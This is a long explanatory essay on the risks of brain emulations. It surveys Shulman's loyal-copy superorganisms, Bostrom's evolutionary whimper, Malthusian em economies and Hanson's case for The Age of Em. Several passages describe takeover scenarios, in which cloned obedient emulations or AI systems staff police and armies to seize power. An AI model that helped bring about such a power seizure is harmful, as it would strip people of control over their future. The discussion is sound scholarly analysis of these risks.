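Some people might accept this bargain already. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might not mind much if her employer deleted her and ran a copy made the night before. Shulman adds that a person who cares about her own survival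 could still accept deletion for a cause, just as some soldiers are willing to die for their country.

A would-be ruler could start with one emulation that seemed loyal, make copies, and put them through psychological tests and staged situations while watching their software run. Once satisfied, she could copy the same saved state billions of times to staff the army, the police and the bureaucracy. Each copy would work briefly before a fresh copy replaced it, so none would have time to change its mind. Shulman notes that there might be one such official for every other resident.

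Superorganisms might also be harder to deter in war. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either can completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a terrible prospect for ordinary people, who would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could regard it as a temporary loss of hardware, because it could use the spoils of war to build more and restart its members from saved files.

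The country with the most productive emulations might not need to fight. At the growth rates Shulman takes from Hanson, an economy of emulations could double every few weeks. A country that allowed superorganisms while its neighbours banned them could soon be rich enough to disarm everyone else. This replaces Bostrom's third and fourth steps. The ruling group gets its advantage from numbers, loyalty and economic growth, and its members might be no cleverer than the person who was scanned.

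Shulman's account still includes enhancement, but through trial and error on many copies more than through one brilliant upload redesigning itself. A superorganism could alter the software of thousands or millions of copies, mimicking drugs or neurosurgery, and keep the versions that performed best. He expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. A group whose members accept deletion could discard the failures and try again, so it would not have to understand the brain first.

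Shulman concludes that emulations would make it easier to form a singleton, and so raise the risk of one with objectionable values. He doesn't think the result must be bad, since a uniform police force could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny. Rival governments could also set up joint teams of inspectors, with copies from each side watching for treaty violations. In this way, many superorganisms might merge into a world government that none of them controlled alone. Shulman therefore suggests selecting and testing the earliest emulations carefully, while people can still influence what their copies will be like.

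Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, that shared values are hard to maintain and that people can cooperate without them. Teams and firms usually inspire more loyalty than nations, and he sees no reason for a whole civilisation of emulations to break this pattern. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. Repeatedly resetting every copy to the same saved state would discard much of this learning. Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains that Shulman attributes to self-sacrifice. For example, an emulation could agree before it was created that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

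This is a good reply to the claim that superorganisms would dominate the economy, where adaptability matters, but a weaker one to the claim that they could seize power. Resetting a police officer every evening may reduce innovation very little, and contracts work only while somebody enforces them. If all the officers enforcing them are copies of one person, everybody else's property depends on that person's continued goodwill. Hanson could answer that a sensible society would never hire its whole police force from one lineage. That is probably right, but safety would then depend on the society making that choice in time.

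### What became of the entry

Bostrom's 2013 paper doesn't list the upload takeover by name. The paper divides existential risks into broad classes with a few examples, so the omission doesn't show that he had changed his mind. The takeover would be a flawed realisation of the kind Bostrom calls unconsummated, in which humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use.

Bostrom's 2013 paper cites Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads for a danger nearly opposite to a takeover by one upload. He lists undesirable competition among a large number of machine intelligences as one possible cause of an "ephemeral realisation", in which a good start is bound to decay. Humanity might then suffer because it had missed its last chance to form a singleton. The paper still names the repressive regime in a note, where he warns that global coordination strong enough to monitor everybody could itself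 lead to permanent tyranny.

The scenario mattered less in later surveys of AI risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reviewed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence and grouped them into changes to society, external constraints on what the AI can do, and ways of designing the AI to be safe. An upload takeover isn't one of these categories because they classify remedies, but one could ask which remedies would work on an upload. Designing its motives from scratch would not, since an upload starts with a person's motives.

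Turchin and Denkenberger classify only disasters that end in human extinction or the end of civilisation. The mathematician who leaves Earth alone would fall outside their scope unless her rule later led to one of these. They argue that if an indifferent AI kept humans on Earth and forbade them to build a second AI, it could leave them without defences against asteroids or engineered diseases. The same could happen under an indifferent upload that banned any technology capable of threatening it.

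Their classification includes uploads as a possible route to human-level AI in a world where superhuman AI is banned or too difficult to build. The danger they discuss is that uploads might not be conscious, which they consider a low risk. They place uploads under AI that doesn't improve itself, so this category excludes the feedback loop that made Bostrom's upload dangerous.

The worry about control by a small group also applies without uploads. Many people now fear that a company's leaders or a faction in a government could use AI to seize power. Their fear is closer to Bostrom's entry on the repressive regime, since the group would use AI to impose its own values. They can also draw on Shulman's Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), which covered intelligent software in general. A coup normally requires the cooperation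 of thousands of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. A group with enough obedient AI systems would need far fewer people, whether or not those systems were uploads.

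## How could a competitive emulation economy be a catastrophe?

In a competitive emulation economy, nobody decides what the future will be like, unlike in a future where one upload or lineage seizes power. Uploads copy themselves, or employers copy them, until most earn only enough to pay for the computers they run on. Anyone who spends time or money on love, play or rest falls behind those who don't. If this continues long enough, the world could become immensely productive yet contain almost nothing that makes life worth living, even though hardly anyone would have chosen that outcome.

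### How wages fall to the cost of running

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply until most people live at bare subsistence. Industrial countries have mostly escaped this because their output has grown faster than their population. Bostrom (2009) thinks Malthus would eventually be right if our social and economic conditions stayed as they are now. His example is the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control. According to figures he cites, Hutterite women have nine children on average, and the sect keeps growing even though many members leave. Given enough generations, groups like this would make up most of the population.

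Biological families take decades to grow, while a computer can copy an upload about as quickly as any large file. Suppose the average upload earns a thousand times her running cost. Output doubles every month, extremely fast by present standards, but the number of uploads doubles every day. After ten days there are 1,024 times as many uploads and only about 1.26 times as much output, so income per head has fallen roughly 800-fold. The average upload now earns about 1.2 times her running cost, and the margin disappears during the eleventh day. From then on, the population can grow no faster than output.

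These numbers are only an illustration. Ten days of daily doubling would require a large stock of idle computers. Once uploads had filled it, each new one would have to wait for more computers to be built or outbid someone else for machine time, and the bidding would raise running costs until they equaled wages. Average income would rise only if output grew faster than the population. If output doubled every month and the law limited the population to one doubling every two months, average income would double every two months. Hanson thinks an upload economy might eventually double every day, but even that would not raise wages if the population grew as fast.

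An upload who foresees a poor life for her copy may refuse to make one, but a few uploads won't refuse. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, imagines that 99% of uploads make one copy a year, while the other 1% also make an extra copy every ten years. If nobody deletes any copies and each copy behaves like its original, the 1% become the majority after about 94 years. For uploads running a thousand times faster than humans, this takes about five calendar weeks.

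Biological humans would have to compete with these uploads for work, and Bostrom expects human wages to fall to around the price of using an upload instead, which may be too little to feed a person. Most humans might then scrape by on savings or state support, unable to afford the anti-ageing medicine that exists by then. *Superintelligence 18* argues that this is unlikely, because humans who own some capital should do well unless others steal it or trick them out of it, or they have too many children. This is a fair objection for people with investments, but it doesn't apply to anyone who had none when wages fell.

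### What competition might remove

Bostrom worries more about what many generations of copying would do to the uploads' minds than about poverty, which alone would not make the upload economy an existential catastrophe. He called one possible result an evolutionary whimper. In an eleven-step appendix to his 2002 paper, he set out his reasoning, which he offered as a suggestive story rather than a proof.

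Bostrom first argues that evolution need not lead to better things. The evolution of simple replicators into humans on Earth is weak evidence of what usually happens, because only a planet where something like this had happened would contain anyone to notice it. Human evolution now looks slow because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years, but uploads can reproduce almost instantly. If they can predict which traits will succeed, they can edit themselves straight away, before any competitor forces them to.

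He then imagines "hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on unprofitable activities and so have less left for making copies or buying hardware. Play evolved in humans and other primates, presumably because it was useful, and it might be useful to uploads too. But nothing guarantees that the useful activities of the future will be ones we value, or that they will involve consciousness.

Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* develops this into two scenarios. In the first, which he calls the mindless outsourcers, uploads buy more and more of their thinking from specialised programs. Sotala (2012) quotes the passage in *Technology will destroy human nature*. An upload stops doing arithmetic because she can rent an arithmetic module when she needs to do her accounts. She then hires a module for language, and later an executive module that scans her goals and manages her personal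 life. Each purchase saves money, so an upload who insists on doing these things herself loses out to those who don't. Eventually, the only things left may be modules that trade with each other and are not conscious.

This scenario depends on whole minds being less efficient than collections of modules, which may not be true. Passing information between modules adds overhead, and some jobs may go best when one mind understands the whole problem. Bostrom claims only that we have no good reason to be confident that whole minds are at least as efficient. Human minds bundle their abilities because evolution had to fit them all into one skull, and software doesn't have this restriction.

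In the second scenario, all-work-and-no-fun, uploads keep whole, conscious minds but lose most of what people now enjoy. Bostrom lists humour, love, art, sport, parenting and philosophy among the things that give human life meaning, and says these were compatible with reproductive success in our past. In an upload economy, endless, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" might succeed instead. He thinks such a world would be radically impoverished even though its inhabitants would be conscious.

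Both scenarios begin with people who have uploaded successfully, and Bostrom would see no loss if they went on living full lives inside computers. He would be just as worried by biological creatures that had evolved to do nothing but work. Computers matter to his argument because they let minds multiply and change so quickly. Finneron-Burns, by contrast, objects to the loss of human bodies.

Sotala compares the process to a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to replicate, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer needed genes for making a protein coat or for anything else except replication, and shorter strands replicated faster. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. Sotala thinks human nature could similarly shrink as technology removes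 the conditions that made it useful.

The comparison with Spiegelman's RNA probably exaggerates how much uploads would lose. Spiegelman supplied everything the RNA needed, but an upload has to earn her hardware, usually by doing difficult work that someone will pay for, so competition would preserve a great deal of intelligence and skill. Bostrom and Sotala fear that uploads would lose whatever employers and customers don't pay for.

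### Losing ground and dying out

The hobbyists could lose in two ways. They might own a shrinking share of the world while remaining as rich as ever, or they might lose their possessions and die out. Bostrom thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether property rights hold.

Suppose hobbyists and workaholics each begin with half the world's wealth. The workaholics reinvest everything, and their wealth grows by 10% a year. The hobbyists spend a little on music, so theirs grows by 9%. After 500 years the hobbyists own about 1% of the total, but they are vastly richer than when they started and, with perfect property rights, could go on playing music forever.

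Bostrom says whether this counts as a whimper depends on how much potential is lost. If the workaholics' lives contain nothing of value, 99% of the world's wealth is wasted. If their lives are half as good as the hobbyists', about half is lost, and it's hard to say whether that is drastic enough to count. Someone who thinks the workaholics live well will see little loss.

Property rights might not hold. According to Slate Star Codex, Hanson hopes that the rule of law will protect rich biological humans as it protects rich minorities today. Rich uploads would be reluctant to confiscate human wealth, in case somebody confiscated theirs next. Uploads who had retired to slow computers would share humans' interest in protecting old savings.

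Property rights seem likely to protect hobbyists for a while and within one legal system. But Hanson expects the upload era to last only one or two calendar years, which fast uploads would experience as thousands of years, and few owners in history have kept their property for that long. Bostrom's argument also covers cosmic distances, over which no court could easily enforce a judgement. Even perfect courts would protect only what somebody already owned. If unclaimed planets go to whoever arrives first, hobbyists who stop to enjoy themselves get fewer of them. Bostrom fears that without nearly perfect enforcement, the hobbyists would die out.

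### Why exact copying and costly display may not help

Bostrom thought in 2004 that trying to prevent mutants from appearing would fail, even though software can be copied exactly. People already differ, so selection can act without new mutations. Some people would happily outsource most of their thinking or make a million copies of themselves. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 18* points out that egoists who don't identify with their copies might agree to be copied without asking what happens to the copies afterwards. There are probably many such people today.

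However, competition might preserve some of what we value. Someone who sings well or tells good jokes shows, in a way that is hard to fake, that she is healthy and clever and has time to spare. If uploads still have to impress partners or customers, they may need music and humour.

Bostrom doesn't think we can rely on this. An upload might prove her abilities with fewer resources by letting an inspector examine her software and work records. Where costly display did survive, it need not be the kind we care about, since burning money shows wealth as well as paying for an opera does. Inherited tastes also lead humans to keep up many displays that no longer bring them any advantage. Uploads would start with the same tastes but could edit them out.

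### Short lives and willing slaves

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that employers in such an economy, if there were little regulation, might find it convenient to make a copy of a worker for a task and switch it off afterwards. According to figures that Hanson uses, quoted by Slate Star Codex, mental fatigue reduces a worker's performance by about 0.1% a minute, and rest restores about 1% a minute. After an hour, a worker has lost about 6% and needs a six-minute break, unless her employer replaces her with a rested copy. Hanson therefore expects many tasks to take about an hour, and many temporary copies to last about as long.

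Shulman notes that employers could regularly save a worker's state and start every short task from the moment when she was most productive, which would work better for them than starting from a rested copy.

The chapter also suggests that digital workers might be much like slaves even if nobody legally owned them, and that employers might select those who liked it. In the reading group, one commenter replied that a low wage isn't slavery, since most people in history were poor and most did not live as slaves do. The commenter added that poor uploads would be free of hunger, cold and sickness, and could live in what we would consider luxury. Another answered that luxury would be a disadvantage if it distracted anyone from work, because an upload who stopped to admire the view would lose her job to one who didn't care about views.

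The first commenter is right that the two conditions differ, and the difference matters for judging an upload's life soon after she is copied. The second commenter is talking about the long run, when the uploads who could enjoy the luxury may no longer exist.

### Would the work be enjoyable?

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from the same chapter that the blog Qualia Computing reprinted in 2017, Bostrom warns against judging uploads' happiness by imagining how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families. In surveys, most living people say they are quite happy or very happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but uploads needn't resemble them. The digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery would make uploads' moods easy to adjust. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood made them the most money.

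Bostrom doubts that a competitive emulation economy would favour happy minds. If people have been at least moderately happy in most times and places, happiness may have been useful, but what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help an edited mind in a data centre. He suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show other people that one was healthy and well liked. If so, humans could be more cheerful than is ideal for getting work done. A sullen or anxious worker who fixates on avoiding mistakes might be the most productive in most jobs, while a joyful one might waste time on fanciful ideas.

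Bostrom describes a worst case and an optimistic case for an upload economy, and doesn't say which is more likely. In the worst case, he imagines someone running up a steep treadmill with aching muscles, whose next break is almost fifty years away and will be her death. In the optimistic case, joyful eagerness is the best state of mind for most jobs, and the economy is close to paradise.

Studies of human workers could fill this gap only partly, because mood, attention and motivation are hard to separate in a human brain. An engineer who could adjust an emulation's attention directly might find that mood made no difference to output. Employers would then have no reason to prefer miserable workers, and a law requiring contentment would cost them almost nothing. The danger is greatest if miserable workers are noticeably more productive. Suppose anxious clerks produce 3% more than happy clerks,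 and competition has pushed pay down to what an anxious clerk needs to cover her running costs. A happy clerk would fall about 3% short and would soon disappear unless somebody subsidised her.

Bostrom adds that constant pleasure would not be enough to make the outcome acceptable, since many moral theories care about other things. He would also like somebody to be able to intervene if things went badly, and wants uploads to be able to die if their lives have become permanently worse than not existing. This might be easy to permit, because an employer could replace the lost worker in seconds, but it would not help an upload whose employer had edited out her wish to die.

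### A Disneyland with no children

Pleasure and pain may eventually disappear. Bostrom thinks a complex artificial agent might work better with an explicit list of goals than with feelings, which human minds inherited from other animals. Consciousness could disappear too, if AI designed from scratch replaced the uploads or if uploads edited themselves so many times that they no longer resembled human minds. The result, which Bostrom calls "A Disneyland with no children", would be a society full of economic and technological marvels "with nobody there to benefit".

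He presents this as an extreme possibility. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, is more confident. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he says he is pretty sure that Malthusian competition between minds that can edit themselves and each other *necessarily* removes everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. For the first million years, an agent might occasionally put some principle ahead of profit, but such agents would eventually go extinct. Alexander thinks a singleton is more likely than this future. In a part of the post he labels crackpottery, his one faint hope is that patterns in the economy might start to replicate and evolve, and might eventually become new creatures who took the economy for the laws of physics.

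His 2016 review of *The Age of Em* makes the argument more concrete. Hanson thinks that people in the upload era will understand brains well enough to make small changes, and Slate Star Codex describes three that employers might want:

- They could suppress sexual desire, which takes up time and attention. Hanson considers it possible that many of the most productive uploads would accept this. Alexander thinks it would happen almost at once, since a high dose of an existing antidepressant can already do it.
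- They could keep every worker on the equivalent of a powerful stimulant. Uploads have no bodies for the drug to harm, and an employer could restore any damaged mind from a backup. A worker whose mind began to wander would simply get a higher dose.
- They could control the parts of the brain that produce feelings of reward. Alexander considers this much worse than slavery, because a slave's owner can't decide what the slave will want.

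Alexander thinks a world that fully used these tweaks would hardly differ from what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he bases on his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its workers with robots, and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Later it has no shareholders either and borrows from automated banks instead. After its last human customers are gone, it makes batteries for lorries that carry raw materials to similar companies. If every company did the same, the economy could grow forever without benefiting anyone.

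Alexander shows convincingly that some edits would be cheap and that employers would want them, but it doesn't follow that competition must remove everything else. Removing someone's capacity for love might also damage her judgement, or make her worse at understanding customers who still fall in love. As long as people with human tastes own capital, some of them will pay for music and company, and workers who can provide them. The Ascended Economy arrives only when owners who never spend anything on themselves hold nearly all the wealth. The hobbyists' shrinking share of wealth could lead to that, but it might take a long time.

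If the tweaked uploads still feel something, they also differ greatly from the automated companies. Alexander grants that using the reward controls generously would create a weaker version of a world converted entirely into pleasure. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure might think that was excellent. If employers used punishment instead, the world would be far worse than an empty one.

### How fast would selection work?

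Uploads could go through a huge number of generations in a year, but selection also requires the same traits to stay profitable long enough to spread. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that rapid technological change prevents this, because by the time one way of doing things has nearly taken over, a new technology has made another way better. Many countries today keep practices that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, and competitors have not eliminated them.

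This suggests that an upload economy might be safest while it is growing and changing fastest. Assadi thinks the pressure could return if technology eventually stagnates, because selection would then have unlimited time to favor whatever is most profitable. Income per person must also stop growing if fixed resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth. The present age of plenty might be a short period between two Malthusian ages.

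Deliberate editing is faster than selection and doesn't require stagnation first. The outcome depends largely on whether people can see what they are losing. If consciousness disappeared in one identifiable edit, a government could ban that edit. Fast uploads would have plenty of time to notice the edited copies while they were still rare, unless those copies had a big advantage.

Gradual loss is harder to prevent because no single edit is obviously the one to ban. An upload might give up daydreaming in return for slightly faster hardware, then gossip, then her interest in her sister's children. Each trade looks good to her when she makes it, partly because the earlier ones have left her with fewer interests to protect. The ability to enjoy oneself might take up very little of a mind's hardware, but even a tiny disadvantage adds up over enough generations of copying.

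### Does only a world government help?

Bostrom suggests redistributing resources so that less productive people, such as hobbyists, don't fall behind. If a workaholic produces 110 units and a hobbyist produces 100, a government could take five from the first and give them to the second, leaving both with 105. But another country might not impose the tax, and its workaholics would keep all 110 and eventually outgrow everyone else. Bostrom concludes that directed evolution may be possible only under a singleton, though a singleton could still contain very diverse groups.

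Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Farming fed more people on the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Competition might change digital minds in a similar way, giving them more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. He thinks a world government could stop such a process, but so could strong coordination between independent powers, or a technology that made defence much easier than attack, because an inefficient society could ignore its competitors if none of them could conquer it.

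Independent parties sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, dividing the sea into numbered spots and drawing lots for them. Everyone moved one spot along each day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Governments also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These cases show that Bostrom's conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Uploads would be harder to police, though. A fisher can see a boat in the wrong place, but an inspector checking whether a rival power was editing its workers to remove their joy would need to access and understand their software.

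Commenters on *Superintelligence 18* discuss another possibility, making each lineage responsible for its own copies. Every lineage would get the same number of votes and the same basic income, however many copies it made. A lineage that multiplied recklessly would then impoverish only itself.

This would protect careful lineages but might not help most uploads. Suppose two lineages each have 1,000 units of income, and one keeps ten members while the other makes a thousand. Members of the first get 100 units each and members of the second get one, so about 99% of the population is poor. Copies would also need some way to leave a lineage that mistreated them, which reopens the question of how many new lineages to allow. One commenter objects that less efficient lineages would have to defend their share against more efficient ones. The proposal assumes a monopoly on force that prevents this,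 so it comes close to requiring a singleton after all.

Assadi shows how someone could estimate the probability of an evolutionary future, but doesn't give an estimate. Someone might see a 40% chance of a lasting world government, a 30% chance of strong enough coordination if there isn't one, and a 30% chance of strong enough defence if coordination fails too. The probability that all three fail is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%. If they think an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, they should give it at least that probability. Getting below 5% takes a lot of confidence. With the other two chances still at 30%, the chance of a lasting world government would have to be about 90%. If all three chances were equal, each would have to be just over 63%.

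He leaves open how bad such a future would be, and warns that preventing it may be impossible or that trying to may create other dangers. A government strong enough to inspect and tax every mind could become the permanent tyranny that Bostrom feared in 2002. Sotala doubts that a singleton would work and expects humanity to vanish eventually whatever we try. Bostrom is less fatalistic, but thinks such competition might be impossible to halt once it began. In that case, people would have to agree on limits before the first uploads started to multiply.

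## What is the case that an emulation world would be a good human future?

Robin Hanson agrees with many critics about what a competitive emulation economy would be like, including the long hours and near-subsistence wages. But he thinks it would be good, because trillions of people who would otherwise never have existed would be glad to be alive. He also argues that biological humans would no longer earn wages but could grow rich on their investments, though he can't promise that they would stay rich or survive.

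### Prediction and approval

In the introduction to his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson says he mostly tries to foresee "what will be, rather than what should be". He assumes that brain emulations, or ems, become cheap, and uses standard results from physics, economics and other fields to work out what happens next. According to Slate Star Codex, he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures that meet his key assumptions, and in at least 10% of all futures.

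Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Someone could therefore accept his forecast of low wages and conclude that governments should restrict copying. He allows for this in a passage quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), where he says that knowing what will happen if we do nothing can help us work out how to change it.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) concludes that a world of brain emulations, or ems, does well both by the standards most people apply to distant futures and by utilitarian ones. He recommends faster research into modelling brain cells, and institutions that mix ems with humans. In 1994 he had already argued against delaying uploads. Computers keep getting cheaper, so if uploading started later, the first uploads could run faster and multiply more quickly. Copies of the first few dozen might fill almost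 every job before anyone else had a chance, and the sudden change could cause wars.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who debated the book with Hanson in June 2016, complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson keeps presenting the em era favourably but, when someone finds his arguments unconvincing, says he is only describing it. Caplan calls this a "motte-and-bailey", which means retreating to a modest claim when attacked and returning to the bold one afterwards. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan* that he wants critics to judge his forecasts by their scope and accuracy, not by how much they like the scenario. Caplan has a point, since Hanson does recommend policies. But whether the forecasts are accurate is a separate question from whether an em world would be good.

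### The argument for em lives

Hanson's case for em lives can be put together from his essay and his book:

1. Ems are people who remember human lives, and they think and feel much as we do.
2. There would be billions of them, and perhaps trillions.
3. Poor people's lives can be worth living, and ems would be poor in a more comfortable way than most poor people have been.
4. Competition favours people who cope well with hard work and who value life even when it is hard.
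5. Most ems would therefore think their own lives were good.
6. Our dislike of their way of life is weak evidence against it, since our ancestors would have disliked ours.

Hanson tries to avoid the philosophical debate about the first premise. He says ems can be happy or sad and have friends, lovers and colleagues, and that almost all of them would be near the normal range of human psychology. Caplan objected on Econlib that this tacitly assumes ems are as human as anyone else. Hanson calls ems his readers' descendants and says little about biological humans, but Caplan thinks nearly everyone would regard the biological humans as their descendants.

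Caplan also doubts that ems would be typical people. Employers would choose whom to copy, and he expects them to choose the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson answered that most of his forecasts don't depend on this. For example, fast copying would push wages down however robot-like the workers were. This is a good defence of the forecasts, but it does little to show that an em world would be good, since a trillion people who care only about work are a less attractive prospect than a trillion people with full lives.

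The second premise matters because many modestly good lives can have more total value than fewer better ones. Suppose the average life today is worth ten units and an em's life is worth one. The lives of eight billion humans are then worth 80 billion units in total, and those of a trillion ems are worth a trillion, more than twelve times as much. This assumes that we should add up value across lives, which many people reject. Bayesian Investor's review of *The Age of Em* (2016) suggests that Hanson may be hinting at such an argument when he discusses charity, because paying for more happy ems might do more good than giving to today's poor. The reviewer thinks the argument deserves a more detailed analysis.

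For the third premise, Hanson points out that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. He expects nearly all em wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting services, and ems to work perhaps twelve hours per subjective day. But ems need not go hungry, get sick or do exhausting physical labour. Since most ems would be poor, poverty wouldn't carry the low status that makes it painful in a rich country.

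Caplan asks us to imagine telling middle-class American parents that their child will earn a subsistence wage, like almost every animal and human who ever lived. This would make them feel worse. Hanson replied that he only asked readers to keep the comparison in mind, and that it isn't his job to make them like the em era. The parents would have good reason to be upset, because their child could have been much richer. But they would probably still be glad that the child had been born, and Hanson's argument depends on comparing the child's life with never being born.

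### Would ems be glad to exist?

Hanson's 1994 essay explains how copying could select for people who want to live. He imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start from scratch because the original would keep her spouse, job and possessions. The lawyer might agree if she thinks the copy would find life worth living. If wages are high enough, she might agree even if the copy begins life owing money for its hardware.

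The copy will share the lawyer's memories and tastes, so she can probably predict its opinion of its life much better than parents can predict their child's. The copy will also remember agreeing to be made. Hanson expects this to make ems more grateful to exist than we are, and more accepting of their place in the world.

This safeguard fails if thieves can steal a copy, or if the law lets employers make copies without permission. Even where it works, copying continues until wages fall to about the lowest that any suitable lawyer will accept, so the extra lives may be only just worth living. They could be much better if wages stay above that level because ems have to pay for hardware. A lawyer might then earn twice the lowest wage she would accept.

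Most ems would be copies of about a thousand people as exceptional as Olympic medallists, billionaires or heads of state. Hanson says they would love their jobs and argues that productive people are happier. But today's medallists and billionaires also have fame or money, and an em who is one of a million identical contract lawyers would have neither. Bostrom thinks anxious minds might be more productive than cheerful ones.

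Hanson ends his summary of the book by saying that to most ems "it seems good to be an em". How good this is as evidence about their lives depends on why they think so. If employers find people who already love hard work, we should probably believe the ems. A keen runner really enjoys a marathon, even though most people would hate it. If an employer instead edited an em until she approved of her life, her approval would be much weaker evidence. Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for more than a limited set of tweaks, so his optimism applies mainly to the period before people learn to make larger changes.

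### Our ancestors' opinion of us

Hanson warns readers to expect their descendants to seem strange. We shudder at how farmers a few centuries ago thought about slavery, war and marriage, and they would have found us strange too. He thinks attitudes change less because of moral progress than most people believe, and more because people adapt to new conditions.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewer finds some hope in a comparison with *Brave New World*. Aldous Huxley called the book a "negative utopia", and much of what he described, such as mass consumerism and drugs that make people happy, is now ordinary. Yet the reviewer thinks most people would still choose today's way of life over that of the 1930s.

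This is a good reason to distrust a first reaction of disgust, but Hanson's explanation also weakens his fifth premise. If attitudes mostly adapt to circumstances, ems would come to approve of their world whether or not it was good, just as we approve of ours. Both their approval and our disapproval would therefore be poor evidence of whether their world was good.

Caplan thinks human nature has stayed largely the same throughout history, and that Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed. He finds Shakespeare's characters more believable than those in modern fiction. If Caplan is right, we can judge ems' lives better than Hanson suggests, at least while ems still resemble us.

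Hanson also tries to evaluate the em era by other people's standards. In the chapter *Choices*, he reports a study of how people judged possible futures for 2050. They cared mostly about whether future people would be honest, warm and caring, and little about wealth, freedom, pleasure or population. Hanson thinks ems would do well by this standard. Most would have decades or centuries of experience, and he expects older minds to lie less and commit fewer crimes. Each clan, meaning all copies of one person, would also be legally liable for what its members did, so it would have a reason to keep them in line.

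However, Hanson suspects that people emphasise kindness when they discuss the distant future partly to show that they respect social norms. If he is right, the study is better evidence of how people like to appear than of which futures are good. Someone who judged futures by kindness alone would also have to prefer a world of friendly slaves to a world of rude but free people, which would be odd.

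### Would employers use pain?

The argument so far assumes that ems are reasonably free. Caplan asked why their owners wouldn't motivate them with hunger, pain or the threat of death, and carry out the threats to make them credible. Hanson had pointed out that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain. Caplan replied that their workers would quit if they did, an option that ems with owners wouldn't have.

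Hanson answered that the slaves of Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union weren't known for being productive. Threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, and ems would need to be creative, careful and persuasive. He thinks ems are best compared with the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody gets good work from those people through torture.

Caplan was not convinced. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly under threat of execution, and says the labour camps were unproductive because their main purpose was to crush enemies. Slave owners have had trouble knowing how much a slave could produce, and if they set the target too high, they punished or killed useful workers. An em's owner would have records of many copies of the same person, and so could set a target that was painful but achievable.

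Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery. If running an em costs $100 a year and a free em will work for $105, owning an em saves an employer only $5 a year. This is a good argument if owned ems and free ems do the same work. But if a free em produces $105 worth of work and terror makes an owned em produce 10% more, the owner gains another $10.50 a year, and competitors who don't use terror will be at a disadvantage.

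Hanson said that we don't have good reasons to expect most ems to be slaves, since most people in history weren't, even when competition was strong. He didn't claim that ems would be free. The Soviet bomb project shows that frightened people can do difficult work, but not that they do it better than willing people. Nobody knows whether terrorizing ems would be profitable over their whole careers. If it would be, the third and fifth premises are seriously doubtful unless the law protects ems.

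### What happens to biological humans?

Hanson expects biological humans to be like retirees. They couldn't compete with ems for work, so most would live on stocks, property and patents, in reasonable comfort and far from the em cities. Their share of the world's wealth would fall, but their total wealth would grow fast.

He assumes that the economy doubles every month. At that rate, $10,000 in investments that kept pace with the economy would grow to about $41 million in a year. People who started with nothing would still have nothing and could no longer earn a wage.

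For most working people, the ability to work is the most valuable thing they have. A thirty-year-old nurse might have $5,000 in the bank and expect to earn more than a million dollars before she retires. If wages collapsed, she would lose nearly everything. In 1994, Hanson advised people to diversify, and suggested financial institutions that would let them trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. People who held a typical mix of assets could then get richer without working, as long as uploads spent enough of their wages repaying loans from the firms those people owned. To make uploads repay, lenders could refuse to lend to any copy whose relatives had deliberately defaulted.

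Hanson admits that many people might not diversify, and might later ask politicians to fix their mistake. He thinks the transition could also take them by surprise if good models of brain cells are the last missing technology. This may be one reason he wants faster research on those models.

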